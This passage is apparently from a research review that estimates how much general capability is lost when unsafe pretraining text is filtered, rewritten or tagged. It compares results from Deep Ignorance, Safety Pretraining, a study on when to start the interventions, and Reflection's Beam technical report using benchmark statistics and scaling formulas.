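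Loss is far more sensitive because it is measured on every token of the test text. If the difference between two models' losses on the same token has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the average difference over a million tokens has a standard error of about 0.0005 nats, or somewhat more because losses within a document are correlated.

Neither calculation accounts for random variation between training runs. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the text, end with slightly different losses and scores. Measuring that variation requires repeated runs.

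### Removing biological threats from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

*Deep Ignorance* aimed to keep knowledge useful for making biological weapons out of models that anyone can download. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in an annealing phase with more instructive and specialised text.

Their filter has up to two stages. For the first, they used a large language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on the dangerous topics. Any document with at least two of these terms fails. In the optional second stage, a small classifier checks the failed documents and passes those it classifies as harmless.

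The word list flags a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. That share is probably lower on the open web, where target documents are rarer. The list includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so a filter that uses the list alone also removes medical and biological text that a developer would want to keep.

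The filtered models are well matched to the unfiltered one. All the models have the same design and processed 550 billion tokens, and the filtered ones made slightly more than one pass over their remaining text. With the list alone, the model read about a tenth of the text twice, which should have almost no effect on the loss. Even if the removed text had not been replaced, the lost-quantity formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants gives a penalty of only 0.0035 nats. When the team used the classifier in the annealing phase, they filled the gaps with documents that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text similar. Any sizeable penalty should therefore come from the content of the removed text.

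The table shows percentage accuracy on four benchmarks. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in annealing | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| List only | List only | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| List only | List and classifier | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
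| List and classifier | List and classifier | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
| List and classifier | List only | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |

Three of the four filtered models have a higher average than the unfiltered one, mostly because of LAMBADA, where one of them gained seven points. That gain would be about three standard errors even on a test of 1,000 passages, and LAMBADA has several thousand, so the choice of passages can't explain it. There is also no obvious reason why training on less virology would improve prediction of a story's last word. Both models filtered with the classifier during annealing did well, so the replacement documents may have helped, or the difference may be variation between training runs.

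On the three tests other than LAMBADA, the filtered models average 58.8% and the unfiltered model 59.0%. The filtered models' scores on these tests have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. If random variation in training affects the unfiltered model as much, the 0.2-point deficit has a standard error of about half a point. At the rate from Gao and colleagues' experiments, the deficit corresponds to a loss penalty of 0.005 nats, with a standard error of 0.012.

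These results are therefore compatible with either no penalty or a penalty of 0.02 nats. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model of this size and training length has a reducible loss of about 0.29 nats, so closing a gap of 0.02 nats would take about 45% more compute.

The MMLU scores are weak evidence of real damage. All four filtered models scored below the unfiltered one, and the two that used only the word list in the annealing phase lost 1.7 and 1.8 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a difference is at most 0.6 points, not counting random variation between training runs. Part of the drop may be intended, because four of the 57 subjects are biological. But if each subject had the same number of questions, accuracy on those four would have to fall by about 25 points to explain the whole drop. That would probably put it at or below chance, so scores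 on other subjects seem to have fallen too.

The team concludes that filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities, and that using the list alone lowered the average by less than a point. Their error bars show variation across repeated attacks on a model, not across repeated training runs. The general comparison uses benchmark scores instead of held-out loss, and covers one model size. They leave scaling trends to future work but have released the models, including checkpoints from the end of the main phase for one model trained without a filter and three trained with filters of different strengths. Other researchers could measure all four models' loss on the same retained text without training anything.

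The filter needed little compute. The word list runs on ordinary processors, and the classifier runs only on the 8% of documents that the list flags, so even the version that used both stages throughout added 0.83% to training compute. That figure includes preparing the list and training the classifier.

### Rewriting unsafe text instead of deleting it

A filter that discards a document also discards its harmless facts, so in *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote documents to try to keep those facts. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text.

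Two classifiers rated each document from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used the higher rating. They first trained only on documents rated 0. They then had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite the documents rated 1 to 3 to explain the risks, and added the rewritten versions to the training data. Finally, they turned the documents rated 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and into short pieces on why such requests are wrong.

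The table shows their results as percentages. The average covers nine benchmarks, including the three in the next columns. TriviaQA tests factual recall without answer choices, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and Winogrande tests whether the model can tell which of two things a sentence refers to. The last column shows how often the model complied with harmful requests after further training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken earlier safety training.

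| Training text | Average | TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | Winogrande | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.8 | 35.2 | 18.8 | 57.5 | 38.8 |
| Rated 0 only | 42.7 | 34.6 | 20.2 | 58.6 | 43.8 |
| Rewritten text added | 43.5 | 33.0 | 20.9 | 61.2 | 33.6 |
| Refusals and moral education added | 42.9 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 60.6 | 20.0 |

The averages lie within 0.8 points of each other. With nine tests of 1,000 questions each and scores of 50%, the choice of questions alone would give each average a standard error of about half a point. The spread is also narrow because three of the tests were so hard for these models that a small loss of ability would barely change the scores. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a score near 20% is no better than guessing. The models scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and below 8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics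 problems.

TriviaQA comes closer to showing a penalty from missing content. Scores fell by 0.6 points when the researchers removed the unsafe text and by another 1.6 when they added the rewritten versions. Rewriting can lose facts. In one example, the original page gives the place and year of a lynching in Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation between a child and a parent, and the printed excerpt mentions neither.

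Maini and colleagues conclude that their interventions do not reduce general ability. But the rewritten text came from a larger model and may be easier to learn from than ordinary web pages, so a benefit from adding it could hide a penalty from removing the original documents. The table of general scores has no error bars or held-out losses, so it can't separate the two effects.

Removing the unsafe text without replacing it made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, whereas filtering gave lasting protection in *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, than for general tendencies such as toxicity. If this is right, filtering for toxicity could make a model less safe as well as incur a loss penalty.

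### Warning tags inside unsafe text

Maini and colleagues also tested a form of labelling. In text rated unsafe, they inserted a warning tag at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length. The model learned to predict the tag like any other token. During generation, a search procedure discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a tag. Together with the other interventions, this reduced harmful compliance to 8.4%. The table of general benchmarks has no row for the tagged model.

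The design itself causes part of the loss penalty. A model that recognises a text as unsafe should give the tag a probability of about 5% at every position, leaving 95% for ordinary words. Its loss on each ordinary word then rises by −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats. On plainly safe text, the model gives the tag almost no probability, so the loss stays the same.

The effect on borderline text is in between. If the model assigns a 20% probability that a news report about a riot is unsafe text, it gives the tag a probability of about 1%, and the loss rises by 0.01 nats per token. An evaluator can remove this increase by rescaling the probabilities, as with control tokens.

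This part of the penalty on safe text should shrink as models get better at predicting which documents the classifiers would have flagged. It would not disappear if the classifiers flag borderline documents inconsistently, because even a perfect model could not predict those flags with certainty. Unlike Korbak and colleagues' control tokens, the warning tag can raise the loss on safe text even though safe text never contained the tag in training.

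### Starting the interventions later

A developer could also train on safe text first and introduce the rewritten and tagged text later. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested this with the same model size, a similar mixture of text and 600 billion training tokens. They started the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. A fourth run, marked 100% in the table, used only safe text.

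| Start of interventions | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2 | 12.7 | 41.3 |
| 20% | 36.7 | 10.0 | 41.2 |
| 60% | 35.6 | 5.8 | 40.5 |
| 100% | 36.1 | 6.0 | 41.1 |

Sam and colleagues see no obvious harm from introducing the interventions early, and perhaps a mild benefit, but TriviaQA accounts for over 80% of the difference between the first and last runs. The other six tests show little effect. If each had 1,000 questions and accuracy were 50%, the standard error of each six-test average would be about 0.65 points, nearly as large as the whole spread.

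TriviaQA is a poor basis for estimating a small loss penalty, because its scores can differ widely between similar models. Here, the model trained only on safe text answered about half as many questions as the one that had the rewritten text from the start, which on its own would look like strong evidence of a content gap. In *Safety Pretraining*, however, the safe-only model did slightly better than the one with rewritten text. It scored 34.6% there, compared with 6.0% here, although the two safe-only models have the same size and a similar training set-up. The researchers may have prompted the models or marked their answers differently.

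The two studies agree much more closely on the six other tests. The safe-only models average 41.0% in the first study and 41.1% in the second, although their scores on individual tests differ by up to 3.5 points. The models trained with rewritten text and refusals from the start average 41.3% in both. In *Safety Pretraining*, the model trained on everything scored 41.1%. None of these choices measurably changed average ability at 1.7 billion parameters.

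The timing experiment lacks a model trained on the original unsafe text, so it can't show on its own a penalty relative to ordinary pretraining. Timing also changes how much synthetic text the model sees. Starting at 60% of training leaves 240 billion tokens for the altered mixture, instead of the full 600 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing matters for safety because more exposure did not always make the models safer. Starting after 20% or 60% often gave the safest models with ordinary text generation, although an immediate start usually worked best with the tag-based search. They report standard deviations for attack success and for a test of the models' internal activity, but not for the general benchmarks.

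### A loss-based test in a 501-billion-parameter model's report

Commercial developers have the compute to measure a loss penalty in much larger models, but they publish little. *Deep Ignorance* reports that by 2025 several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful pretraining text, but none had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it tested the result.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a suitable test but gives no result for safety filtering. Beam has 501 billion parameters, uses 23.4 billion of them for each token, and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection removed sexually explicit and similar material and scrubbed sensitive personal information from the training text. The report's account of this filtering and scrubbing doesn't include the share of text removed or a comparison with a model trained without these steps.

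The general method is very close to what such a comparison would need. Reflection trains a series of models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, with and without a proposed change. It fits the curve

L(C) = a · C^b + c

to the ordinary models' validation loss, where C is training compute and b is negative. From the curve, Reflection calculates what it calls compute efficiency, which is the reciprocal of the equal-loss compute ratio. Efficiency of 0.8 means a ratio of 1.25.

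Reflection treats changes of less than 5% as noise from random seeds and sampling. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a 5% change in compute corresponds to a loss difference of only about 0.002 nats for an ordinary 6-billion-parameter model with Beam's ratio of roughly 1,000 training tokens per active parameter. A penalty of 0.01 nats would give a compute ratio of about 1.27, well above the noise. These figures are approximate because Beam's design is different, but the method could clearly detect penalties that the benchmark comparisons would miss.

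According to the report, every change to the pretraining recipe must go through this test, including changes to the data mixture. If Reflection applied the rule to its safety filters, it has already measured how their loss penalty changes over a twentyfold range of model sizes. The result would be easy to interpret only if the validation text contained none of the material the filters exclude.

The method also deals with a weakness of small experiments, which usually have more fresh text than they need. Beam's training run repeats much of its text, averaging 1.7 passes. When Reflection trains a smaller model, it cuts the supply of text in proportion, so the smaller model repeats each source about as often as Beam will. A filter that would force Beam to repeat more text therefore forces the smaller model to do so too.

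Reflection does publish a trend for quality filtering. It sorted English web text into 20 quality tiers with equal numbers of tokens and varied how many tiers it kept. The smallest models did best with the top three tiers, or 15% of the text, and the largest with the top six, or 30%. For Beam, a much larger run than any in the trial, Reflection kept nine tiers, or 45%. This supports Mizrahi and colleagues' finding that the best filter becomes less strict with scale, which Nait Saada and colleagues dispute. Both groups chose the best share by benchmark accuracy, while Reflection measured validation loss in its trials.

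A safety filter would affect the supply of text far less. If Reflection removed another 1% of Beam's unique text and kept the run the same length, the average number of passes would rise only from 1.73 to 1.75. Any penalty would therefore have to come almost entirely from the content of the removed text.
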